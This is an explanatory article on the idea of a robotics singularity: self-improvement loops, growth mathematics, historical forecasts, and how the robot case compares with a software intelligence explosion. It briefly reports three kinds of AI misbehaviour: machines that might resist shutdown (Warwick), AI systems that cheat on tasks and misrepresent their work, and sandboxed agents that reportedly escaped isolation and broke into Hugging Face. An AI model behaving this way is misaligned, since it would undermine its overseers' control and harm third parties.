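# The idea of a technological singularity in robotics: robots that improve themselves beyond human understanding and control

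## What does "singularity" mean when it is said of robots?

A robotics singularity is a hypothetical point at which robots improve and reproduce themselves so fast that people can no longer understand or control the process. The idea draws on two feedback loops. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, mostly in software. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. For either loop to take robots beyond human understanding and control, machines would have to take over a great deal of work that people now do for them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how people collect and review the data from which robots learn, diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training, and usually decide which update to keep.

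### The other singularity in robotics

Engineers who program robot arms use the same word for something much more ordinary, a position of the arm in which the hand cannot move in certain directions. The textbook chapter *Velocity Kinematics and Statics* (Lynch and Park, 2017) gives the example of an arm with two joints that moves in a plane, like a human arm lying on a table, with a shoulder and an elbow. While the elbow is bent, the two joints together can push the hand in any direction across the table. When the elbow angle is 0 degrees (arm straight) or 180 degrees (forearm folded back), the joints can at most swing the hand sideways, and no combination of joint speeds moves it along the line of the arm.

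A matrix called the Jacobian converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the hand. For this arm, its determinant is L1 × L2 × sin(θ2), where L1 and L2 are the lengths of the two links and θ2 is the elbow angle. The determinant is zero only at the two positions above, so the matrix has no inverse there. This is a problem because a programmer usually specifies how the hand should move, and the controller must calculate the joint speeds from that.

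The problem begins before the arm is fully straight. If each link is one metre long and the hand must move towards the shoulder at 10 centimetres a second, an elbow bent by 10 degrees has to turn at about 66 degrees a second. At a bend of 1 degree it has to turn at about 660 degrees a second, and when the arm is fully straight no finite speed is enough. Robohub's *3 types of robot singularities and how to avoid them* explains to lay readers that a real joint cannot reach the infinite speed that appears in the equations.

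People who work with robots use both meanings, and RoboDK, a maker of robot-programming software, defines them side by side. Both come from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula breaks down, often because a quantity in it becomes infinite.

### How the word came to technology

The technological meaning goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written in 1958, his friend Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam reported the remark in a single sentence and did not explain what would cause such a singularity.

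The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument covers how the machines would be designed but not who or what would build them.

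The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge then popularized the word. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It listed four routes to that point, none of which mentioned robots: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, and he thought that von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress. He expected that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

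### Three uses of the word for robots

Writers on robots have since extended the term to mean different things, and much of the confusion about a robotics singularity comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

One use is simply Vinge's event with a body attached. RoboDK's definition is of this kind: robots and AI become so sophisticated that they surpass people or become indistinguishable from them, and the old rules of life and society break down. The runaway process here happens in the machine's intelligence, and the robot is the means by which that intelligence acts. (The definition is also loose. A robot that nobody could tell from a human being would be remarkable, but it need be no harder to govern than a human being.)

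Another use of the word does not involve superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, a short comment on the website Robohub, Payne (2014) proposed that self-replicating robot factories are a "much stronger candidate" for a robotic singularity than AI. Robots would build factories that made more robots, limited only by unavoidable constraints on resources. Payne offered no figures and no mechanism, so the comment is evidence only of how people use the word. But it raises a possibility that Good's argument leaves out, that a machine does not have to be cleverer than its makers to be good at copying itself. Payne's factories would produce the glut of riches but would not be a singularity by Vinge's test.

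In the remaining use, "singularity" means a point past which people cannot predict or govern machines, whatever the cause. An article in Scientific American reports the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that self-aware, self-improving machines will eventually evolve beyond people's ability to control or even understand them. The article also discusses how hard it would be to maintain rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, once robots begin to program one another.

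The horizon is defined by an effect on people, while superintelligence and self-reproducing factories are possible causes of that effect. A workable definition of a robotics singularity needs both the cause and the effect. With only the cause, it would include any factory in which robots assemble robots, even one that its owners understand and can switch off. The effect alone is also too broad, because people can lose understanding or control of technologies that have nothing to do with robots.

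### How a present-day robot acts and learns

Most of what a robot can improve today is software. A robot's policy is the controller, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot learning, gives the example of an arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The policy receives a view of the object and produces the next motion of the arm and gripper. A vision-language-action model is a general policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Researchers build it on a model that has already learned from images and text, so it starts with some understanding of what "the red cup" refers to.

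The harness is the code, memory, prompts and stored skills that the robot uses alongside these learned models. A robot can improve through its harness alone, without any change to the neural network. For example, it can save a recovery move that worked and use it again at the next failure.

A policy can learn by imitating human demonstrations, or by trial and error with a score for each outcome. Trials on a real robot take time and supervision, wear out the hardware, and usually require someone to reset the objects afterwards. These drawbacks make simulation appealing, because a policy can practise in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. Some simulators are physics programs that people write by hand, while others, called world models, learn from recordings to predict what follows an action. Both kinds can be wrong, and Luo and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit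 the errors of a world model. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

### Four loops

Robots could improve or multiply themselves in four ways, each of which can feed on its own results.

Robots can improve their skills. A robot attempts a task, trains on what worked, and tries again with a better policy. This becomes a loop when the better policy also lets the robot gather better experience. For example, a robot arm that has learned to lift a cup can start learning to pour from it.

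Robots can improve the way they learn as well as their skill at a task. Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot arm that trains with a penalty for letting an object slip. Practice under a fixed penalty improves the arm's grasp, but a search that revises the penalty changes how the arm learns, which more practice under a fixed penalty cannot do. Zhou and colleagues use "improvement procedure" for the part of a system that produces changes to the robot and decides which to keep. Improvement is recursive when the procedure can also revise itself and its revisions make later gains larger. Showing that this has happened requires carefully matched comparisons.

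Robots can improve their bodies by designing and fitting better grippers, motors or sensors. The two surveys barely cover this. Luo and colleagues place the autonomous design of robot bodies outside their scope. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, each generation of a robot passes on its models, harness, improvement procedure and stored experience, but hardware isn't included.

Robots can also increase their numbers by building robots that help build more robots. This loop doesn't require the robots to get better, but it does require a supply of parts, materials and energy.

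The loops can speed one another up. A larger fleet gathers more experience, which improves the robots' skills, and more skilful robots can do more factory work, which enlarges the fleet. The loops can also interfere with one another. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot may rely on a learned fix that stops working once someone replaces its gripper, so a better body can undo gains in skill. A robotics singularity in the full sense would require gains that survive such changes over many rounds.

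### Two thresholds

These loops would become a singularity if they caused people to lose understanding and control of the robots. People lose understanding when they can no longer explain or predict the robots' behavior well enough to judge whether a change was an improvement. They lose control when they can no longer correct or stop the robots in time.

Robots can improve or copy themselves without passing beyond human understanding or control. An arm can practise a grasp overnight in a locked laboratory, and its engineers can then test the new policy and restore the old one. A system can propose new training code that a person reads before anyone runs it. Robots can design a gripper that people must approve before production. A factory can produce copies of one fixed, fully documented robot for years and still stop when its owners cut the power or the supply of chips. Payne himself expected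 whoever got into robot factories early to become the tycoons of the coming age, which assumes that somebody remains in charge.

Luo and colleagues explicitly state that human demonstration, correction and approval can remain part of a self-improvement loop. Zhou and colleagues are stricter and require that no person write changes into the robot's models, harness or improvement procedure. Even under their definition, people could set limits on the robot's work and switch it off.

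Whether people keep control depends on how fast the loop runs relative to how fast they can examine the changes it makes. Suppose a team needs a week to examine one change to a robot. If the robot produces one change a month, the team has time to spare. If it produces one a day, six unexamined changes pile up every week, and the team must slow the robot, hire more examiners or let some changes through unexamined. A slow loop with careless supervision could therefore end in a loss of control that a fast loop with good supervision avoids.

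A machine can also cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. Nobody can work out a policy's behaviour by looking at the millions of numbers in its neural network, yet a robot that runs on that policy may have an emergency stop that works. People might fully understand a simple self-copying machine and still be unable to round up all the copies.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

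Talk of a singularity often treats "exponential" as a synonym for "out of control", and Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway". Exponential growth contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Let x be the number of robots. If each robot helps to build others at a constant rate k, then

dx/dt = kx

and x doubles at regular intervals for ever. With k = 0.1 a year, the doubling time is about 6.9 years. The number becomes very large, but at every date it is finite.

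The picture changes if robots also become more productive as their number grows, say because a larger fleet learns faster. A simple way to write this is

dx/dt = kx^(1+e)

where e is a constant that measures the strength of the extra feedback (it has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms). The growth rate per robot is now kx^e, so with e = 0.5 a fourfold increase in robots doubles the rate at which each of them adds to the stock. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating from a starting value x0 gives

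x(t) = (x0^(−e) − ekt)^(−1/e)

When e is above 0, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e k x0^e), and x becomes infinite. For k = 0.1 a year, e = 0.5 and x0 = 1, this happens after 20 years. Each doubling in this example takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This kind of growth, called hyperbolic, is closer than exponential growth to what Vinge described, since he expected each generation of intelligent machines to create the next in even less time.

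The sign of e determines how growth compares with exponential growth. If robots find it harder to add to their stock as it grows, e is below 0 and growth is slower than exponential, as these values for k = 0.1 and x0 = 1 show.

| Years | e = −0.5 | e = 0 (exponential) | e = 0.5 (hyperbolic) | Next doubling when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 years |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.9 years |
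| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 1.5 years |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 | 3.5 months |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 | 11 days |

The three curves are close together for the first ten years, so anyone measuring a real, noisy process could easily mistake one for another.

No physical quantity can follow the hyperbolic curve to infinity. If x counts robots in millions, so that x0 = 1 is a starting stock of a million, and k and e stay as before, the formula gives 400 trillion robots when about nine hours of the 20 years remain, and another 400 trillion in the next two and a half hours. Long before then the builders would run short of metal, energy or room, and no factory can make a machine in less time than its slowest step takes. Measures of skill have limits too, since a robot's success rate at a task cannot exceed 100 per cent. At some point e must fall below zero, and the curve flattens. The infinity is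 a sign that the equation no longer describes the robots, just as the infinite joint speed is for the straightened arm.

Researchers have nonetheless found faster-than-exponential curves useful for describing the past. An essay published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving traces the practice from Heinz von Foerster's 1960 work on world population, through Michael Kremer's million-year population series, to Robin Hanson's work on economic output. Such a curve can remain useful for describing earlier years even if growth later slows. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report on the economy as a whole, counts "output going to infinity in finite time" among the objections to such models but still concludes that explosive growth driven by advanced AI is plausible.

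The date at which a formula reaches infinity is therefore of little use as a forecast for robots. The number of doublings before growth reaches its limits matters more, as does whether human supervision keeps pace during those doublings. Robots that double in number every seven years could become too numerous for a fixed number of inspectors to supervise, but the same inspectors might remain fully in control if growth were hyperbolic and stopped after two doublings for lack of parts.

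## Who predicted that robots would outrun their makers, and how have the predictions fared?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the most detailed forecasts that robots would overtake people. In the 2008 version of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He was sure that such robots would go on to outperform people at all physical and intellectual work. He predicted that by 2050, mass-produced robot scientists would have made most of the discoveries known to science.

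### Moravec's ladder

Moravec assumed that a robot's competence increases with the power of its computer. To estimate the human brain's computing power, he started with the retina, which detects edges and movements in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each, or ten million detections a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer would need 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) to do the retina's job. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's image-processing tissue, which gives 75 million MIPS for the whole brain. He rounded this up to 100 million.

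A home computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, so its power had to grow ten-thousandfold, or double a little over 13 times. Moravec expected this to take 20 or 30 years, with four generations of general-purpose robots in that time.

| Generation | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | Date | Main ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | Lizard | Perhaps 2010 | Simple chores, within the limits of its program |
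| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | None given | Learns from rewards and penalties |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | None given | Rehearses tasks in simulation |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | 2040 | Reasons abstractly and generalizes |

Moravec expected people to improve the early generations of robots until the robots could take over the research themselves. Commercial success would attract investment, which would pay for better robots, and these would sell in larger numbers and attract more investment.

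Only the first date has passed. Moravec expected that by 2010 robots as big as people could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners were already on sale when he wrote, and they have sold very well since, but they do one job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, helps check his prediction for the other chores. Rivière and Denain graded the best robot they could find for each task on a list, whatever the robot's shape.

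They found no robot that could take out the trash from start to finish. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus had picked up a bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but it did this in a training warehouse and without walking. A wheeled robot from Loki Robotics had carried a bag out of a building by elevator, about ten times slower than a person. It has one arm and cannot close the bag. Delivery has gone better. Robots bring food to paying customers in several cities, though only within small zones. Sixteen years after Moravec's date, no single machine does all four chores he listed.

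Robots have acquired some of the abilities Moravec predicted for later generations before they could reliably do the work of the first. Laboratory robots already learn from rewards and practise in simulators, which he expected of the second and third generations. Some also use language models to work out what to do and in what order, which is closer to the fourth.

Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. By his measure, computers are now powerful enough. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion low-precision operations a second, against the 100 trillion instructions he thought necessary. The comparison is rough, and most robots carry less powerful computers than this. Still, robots cannot yet assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests that computing power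 isn't enough. It may well be necessary, however, since the neural networks behind recent progress in robotics need chips of this kind for training.

Moravec also thought that the robot's body was no obstacle, because industrial arms could already do manual work. People still disagree about this. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant argues that the humanoids now on sale are far less skilled than humans at handling objects.

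### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's explanation of why robots lagged has held up better than the dates he predicted. Computers easily do things people find hard, such as long calculations, but struggle with things people do without effort, such as recognizing a cup and picking it up. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Hundreds of millions of years of finding food and escaping predators made the brain extremely good at recognition and navigation. Arithmetic did nothing for survival, so people do it with circuits that evolved for other purposes. Moravec estimated that hundreds of billions of neurons take minutes to do a sum that a few hundred, wired for the purpose, could do in milliseconds. Perception feels simple only because the brain does it so well, so how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate.

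The paradox affects some physical skills more than others. Rivière and Denain found that robots navigate far better than they handle objects, and their main explanation is that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

The paradox also doesn't show how quickly robots will catch up, and experienced roboticists have both overestimated and underestimated the pace. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or 18 months. As he recounts in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Holson had thought several of the tasks required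 a sense of touch, but the company's robots did them using only cameras. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

These were demonstrations, though. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the tasks at around 52 per cent, and they saw no evidence that the robot could open any lock other than those in its demonstrations. Holson himself warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards handling such variety seems to require about ten times as much data.

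### Warwick, Joy and Kurzweil

Other well-known forecasts focused more on what would happen after robots caught up. In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued that machines would become more intelligent than people, who might then be unable to stop them. He argued that companies would automate to save money, and armies would give their weapons more autonomy for fear of falling behind. Machines that could modify themselves might resist being switched off, even if nobody had designed them to.

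According to the book's cover, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and be more intelligent than people in 10 to 50. No robot had the brain power of a cat by 2002, and the second prediction runs until 2047, which is too wide a range to be much of a forecast. In a review for the New Statesman, John Durant objected that computers express human power rather than threaten it, and he wondered why Warwick kept building such machines if he believed his own thesis. That question concerns Warwick's consistency and does not address his argument about economic and military pressure.

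Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about robots copying themselves than about their intelligence. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in 2000, grouped robots with engineered organisms and microscopic machines because all three might reproduce themselves. A self-copying machine can multiply a single mistake, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Joy thought that computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that a robot able to make evolved copies of itself would then be only a small step away. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. The 2030 date has not yet passed, but Joy asserted the "small step" without working out what a robot would need in order to build another.

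The inventor Ray Kurzweil used almost the same grouping in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He used "robotics" to mean AI at or above the human level, with or without a body. He expected computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. Like Moravec, he reasoned from computing power, but his estimate for the brain was about a hundred times higher, at 10 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. The A100 cost many times more than $1,000 and reached about a thirtieth of that speed.

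Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045. The most important robots in its argument are microscopic, and he expects them to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. The book therefore offers little guidance on when larger robots will be able to do physical work or build one another.

These forecasts are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Joy drew on Moravec and Kurzweil for his view of intelligent robots, and all three relied on the growth of computing power. If that growth does not produce competence, all their dates lose their basis.

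### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks is a sceptic who helped found several robot companies and began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give only an earliest year. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, an AI system at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048.

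In mid-2026, Brooks closed two of his robot predictions early and counted both as correct (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He had predicted that two kinds of robot would not be in use before 2028: one that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and one that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door. He knew of no solid demonstration of any of the care tasks and no plausible demonstration of the delivery.

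Brooks's record is good, but the form of his predictions makes it look better than it is. A prediction that something will not happen before a certain year comes true even if it never happens, so a sceptic can score well without knowing when anything will arrive. Brooks also grades his own predictions, and the case of the taxi company Waymo shows why that matters. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers in five major cities with nobody at the wheel, so by an ordinary reading Brooks was too pessimistic by several years.

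Brooks does not concede the point, because people still help the cars. Remote staff advise cars that are stuck, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars blocked junctions while waiting at dark traffic lights for a person to confirm what they should do. This help may not matter to passengers, but Brooks's distinction is fair when the question is whether robots can do without people.

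Brooks admits to other misses. He predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 but had no idea that it would be large language models. He was too optimistic about research into robots for elderly care and about space tourism. He also failed to foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. He puts the growth at 38 per cent a year, which doubles the total about every 26 months. This miss is the most relevant to robots, because Brooks doubts the promises of humanoid companies partly on the grounds that no technology has ever spread as fast as they expect. Falcon 9 shows that the use of complicated hardware can grow faster than an experienced sceptic expects, at least when people are building it.

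Brooks's next prediction may be harder to score. In 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would show a robot that could get around just about any American home before 2026, and he says that none has yet. Rivière and Denain report that a Physical Intelligence robot tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it often failed at the first attempt. The two claims are compatible, because Brooks requires the robot to cope with steps, clutter and narrow gaps, but they give very different impressions of how close home robots are.

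### Forecasts now on record

Metaculus, a website that pools the estimates of many forecasters, has run two questions on general AI since 2020. The less demanding one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It requires a single system, not necessarily a robot, to pass a conversation test, a set of language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game.

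The stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires the system to be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable hardware and readable instructions, according to a copy of the question's conditions on the forecasting site Mantic.

| Reading | Weakly general AI (median) | First general AI (median) | Gap |
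|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Metaculus, between late June and early October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The model car probably explains part of the gap. In October 2025, the forecast on a separate Metaculus (2024) question was that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in August 2032, within a year of the stricter AI question's median at the time. But only 53 people had answered it, and the stricter AI question is harder in other ways too. For example, it includes a two-hour conversation test with images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine.

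The medians are also less precise than they look. The median date for weakly general AI moved back by eight months and then forward by more than nine within about a year. In the latest reading, the middle half of the forecast for the stricter question runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

The November 2030 date for the model car is bold given what robots can do now. The closest Rivière and Denain found to furniture assembly was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. But Holson's challenges show how quickly a company can produce a single demonstration once it collects data for the task.

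Forecasters have also become more confident about cheap robots. In October 2025 they gave a 45 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, and the chance was 74 per cent on a Metaculus page from July 2026. The price is easier to achieve than the general ability to learn tasks. Unitree's G1 humanoid already sells for $13,500, but when the Chinese company MindOn had one water plants, it poured some of the water on the leaves and the floor.

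Forecasters expect fewer homes to have such robots than some manufacturers promise. In October 2025, the 23 people who had answered a Metaculus (2024) question expected companies to sell about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic work worldwide before 2031. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid company who expects robots in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes.

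## How does the argument about robots differ from the argument about general AI?

Good argued that a machine able to do its designers' work could design a better version of itself. For software, that work is AI research, most of which happens on computers. For robots, it also includes running physical trials, making parts and building factories, which take longer and cost more than work on computers.

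### The two arguments side by side

The argument for an intelligence explosion in software has three premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. Better AI systems do more of that work, and do it faster and better.
3. Further improvements do not become harder to find so quickly that this cancels the gain.

If all three are true, AI progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of computer chips and human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defend a cautious version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think an intelligence explosion is possible but call the evidence preliminary.

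The argument for robots has the same form:

1. Robots under the control of AI can do the work of improving and building robots.
2. Better robots, or simply more of them, do more of that work.
3. Each round produces enough improvement, or enough new robots, to support a larger round.

If these are true, robots improve or multiply with less and less human help.

Automating the work of making better robots is much harder than automating AI research. AI research consists of writing code, running experiments on computers and deciding what to try next. Building robots from raw materials also involves mining, machining, chip-making, assembly and construction. AI systems could therefore take over most AI research while people still made every robot.

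The arguments also differ in what could stop the feedback loop. AI research slows down when good ideas become hard to find. Robots could multiply without new ideas, but every robot uses up metal, energy and factory time.

Neither loop requires machines to do everything, but the tasks that people must still do limit how far output can grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a simple version of this limit for physical production. If people must still do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a similar limit for AI research. Under this formula, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine-tenths of them.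 The second figure is so large because Tadepalli assumes that plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce work on others.

The number of chips limits AI labour, however. If that number stays the same while AI systems learn to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli concludes that a software explosion needs fast progress both in the share of research tasks that AI can do and in the amount of research that each chip supports.

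### One change in two settings

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, proposes a change to the code that trains a model. It runs the new code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and automatic tests score the result. If the score falls, the agent restores the old file. With a hundred sandboxes, it can test a hundred changes at once.

Suppose the agent proposes that a robot arm grasp a cup from the side instead of from above. The old method works in 80 per cent of attempts, and the engineers want to know whether the new one works in 90 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 200 attempts with each method to tell these rates apart. If an attempt takes a minute, including the time to put the cup back, the comparison takes nearly seven hours. Comparing a hundred new methods with the old one would take two weeks, with the arm running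 day and night.

Luo and colleagues compare digital and physical self-improvement on seven points:

| | Digital systems | Physical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the outcome | Tests that a computer can run, scores, judgements by other models | Sensors, human checks, learned detectors |
| Cost of trying a change | Computing | Computing, robot time, resets, wear, supervision |
| Undoing a change | A saved copy often restores everything | A saved copy restores the software, but damage may remain |
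| Starting again | Often just a fresh process | May need a person, or a policy that resets the scene |
| What shifts between trials | Tasks, tools and tests | These, plus calibration, objects and hardware |
| What the system can change | Prompts, code, rewards, workflows | These, plus controllers, models of motion and the interface to the body |
| Danger of a faulty check | The change may fit the test and not the task | The robot may learn to repeat a faulty action |

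Errors in the outcome check are especially dangerous because more trials do not remove them. If the side grasp works only 75 per cent of the time, and its failures often leave the cup wedged against the gripper, a camera-based detector might count three in five failures as successes. The side grasp would then score 90 per cent and replace a better method, and further trials would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

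Wear can also distort the comparison. If the arm tries the old method in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, its finger pads may be smoother by then, which makes the new method look worse than it is. The engineers can make the comparison fair by alternating the two methods, but they can't restore the pads from a saved file.

Digital trials have some of the same problems. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so a good score does not prove that a change was an improvement. People also cannot undo everything that happens in a digital trial. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

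AI research also takes more computing and time than the example of a single code change suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Training a leading model can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, concludes that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on one another.

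An AI agent can try thousands of grasps in a simulator, but a grasp that works there may fail on a real robot arm (the sim-to-real gap), so somebody still has to test the best few on the arm.

### Why the robot loop would probably start later and run more slowly

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion. They argue that mental work is easier to automate than physical work. Tasks in AI research are less varied than physical tasks, and documents and screen recordings already show how people do them, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Software also avoids many of the practical difficulties robots face in real workplaces.

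They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower at first, partly because robot technology improves more slowly. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they guess a doubling every one to four years. This wide range gives the argument only weak support, because at the fast end robots would improve about as quickly as algorithms.

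Their argument from time lags is stronger. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run very many copies immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, and the estimate holds if a run like that is equivalent to a researcher's working day. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that future AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's.

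Robots have no equivalent of this sudden increase. Davidson and Hadshar point out that even after someone developed a perfect humanoid, making millions of them would take years, and that building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

The lag affects some of the robot loops more than others. A robot's policy is software, so once one arm has learned a better grasp, its owner can send the policy to every identical arm within minutes. Skills could therefore spread almost as fast as other software, but only to existing robots. Better bodies and additional robots take longer because factories have to build them.

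### Why the robot loop could still be the stronger one

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. This seems to contradict Davidson's other position, but a feedback loop that starts late and runs slowly can still be more likely to keep going.

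The uncertainty about software comes from the need for discoveries. If the number of chips is fixed, AI systems can increase the supply of AI labour only by finding ways to make AI better or run it with less computing power. Economists describe the outcome with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research, and fades if r is below 1.

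Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but for two of them the uncertainty range extends well below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly during the period they cover and probably caused some of the progress. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for the efficiency with which AI systems use chips, just above the threshold of 1. When he varied the uncertain inputs to his model, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations.

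Binder argues that an economy able to build its own workers can grow by building more of them, without new science or technology. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that if technology stayed the same, the stock of robots would grow at a constant rate as long as resources did not run short. If better technology made robots twice as easy to build, the growth rate would double.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to software, though, because it holds the number of chips fixed but lets factories multiply. In practice, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this economic loop can add to the research loop. The industrial case also makes a more demanding assumption, that robots can already do all the physical work needed to make more robots.

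"Recursive self-improvement" is too strong a term for factories that only make more of the same robots. It fits once the growing stock of robots also helps to make robots better or cheaper to build.

### Would general AI lead to capable robots?

AI that could do all mental work might remove the main obstacle to capable robots. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. An AI with these skills would need only a machine to control.

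Binder thinks suitable machines already exist or would be fairly easy to build. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they could not see or think, engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Simple hands can also do a lot. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

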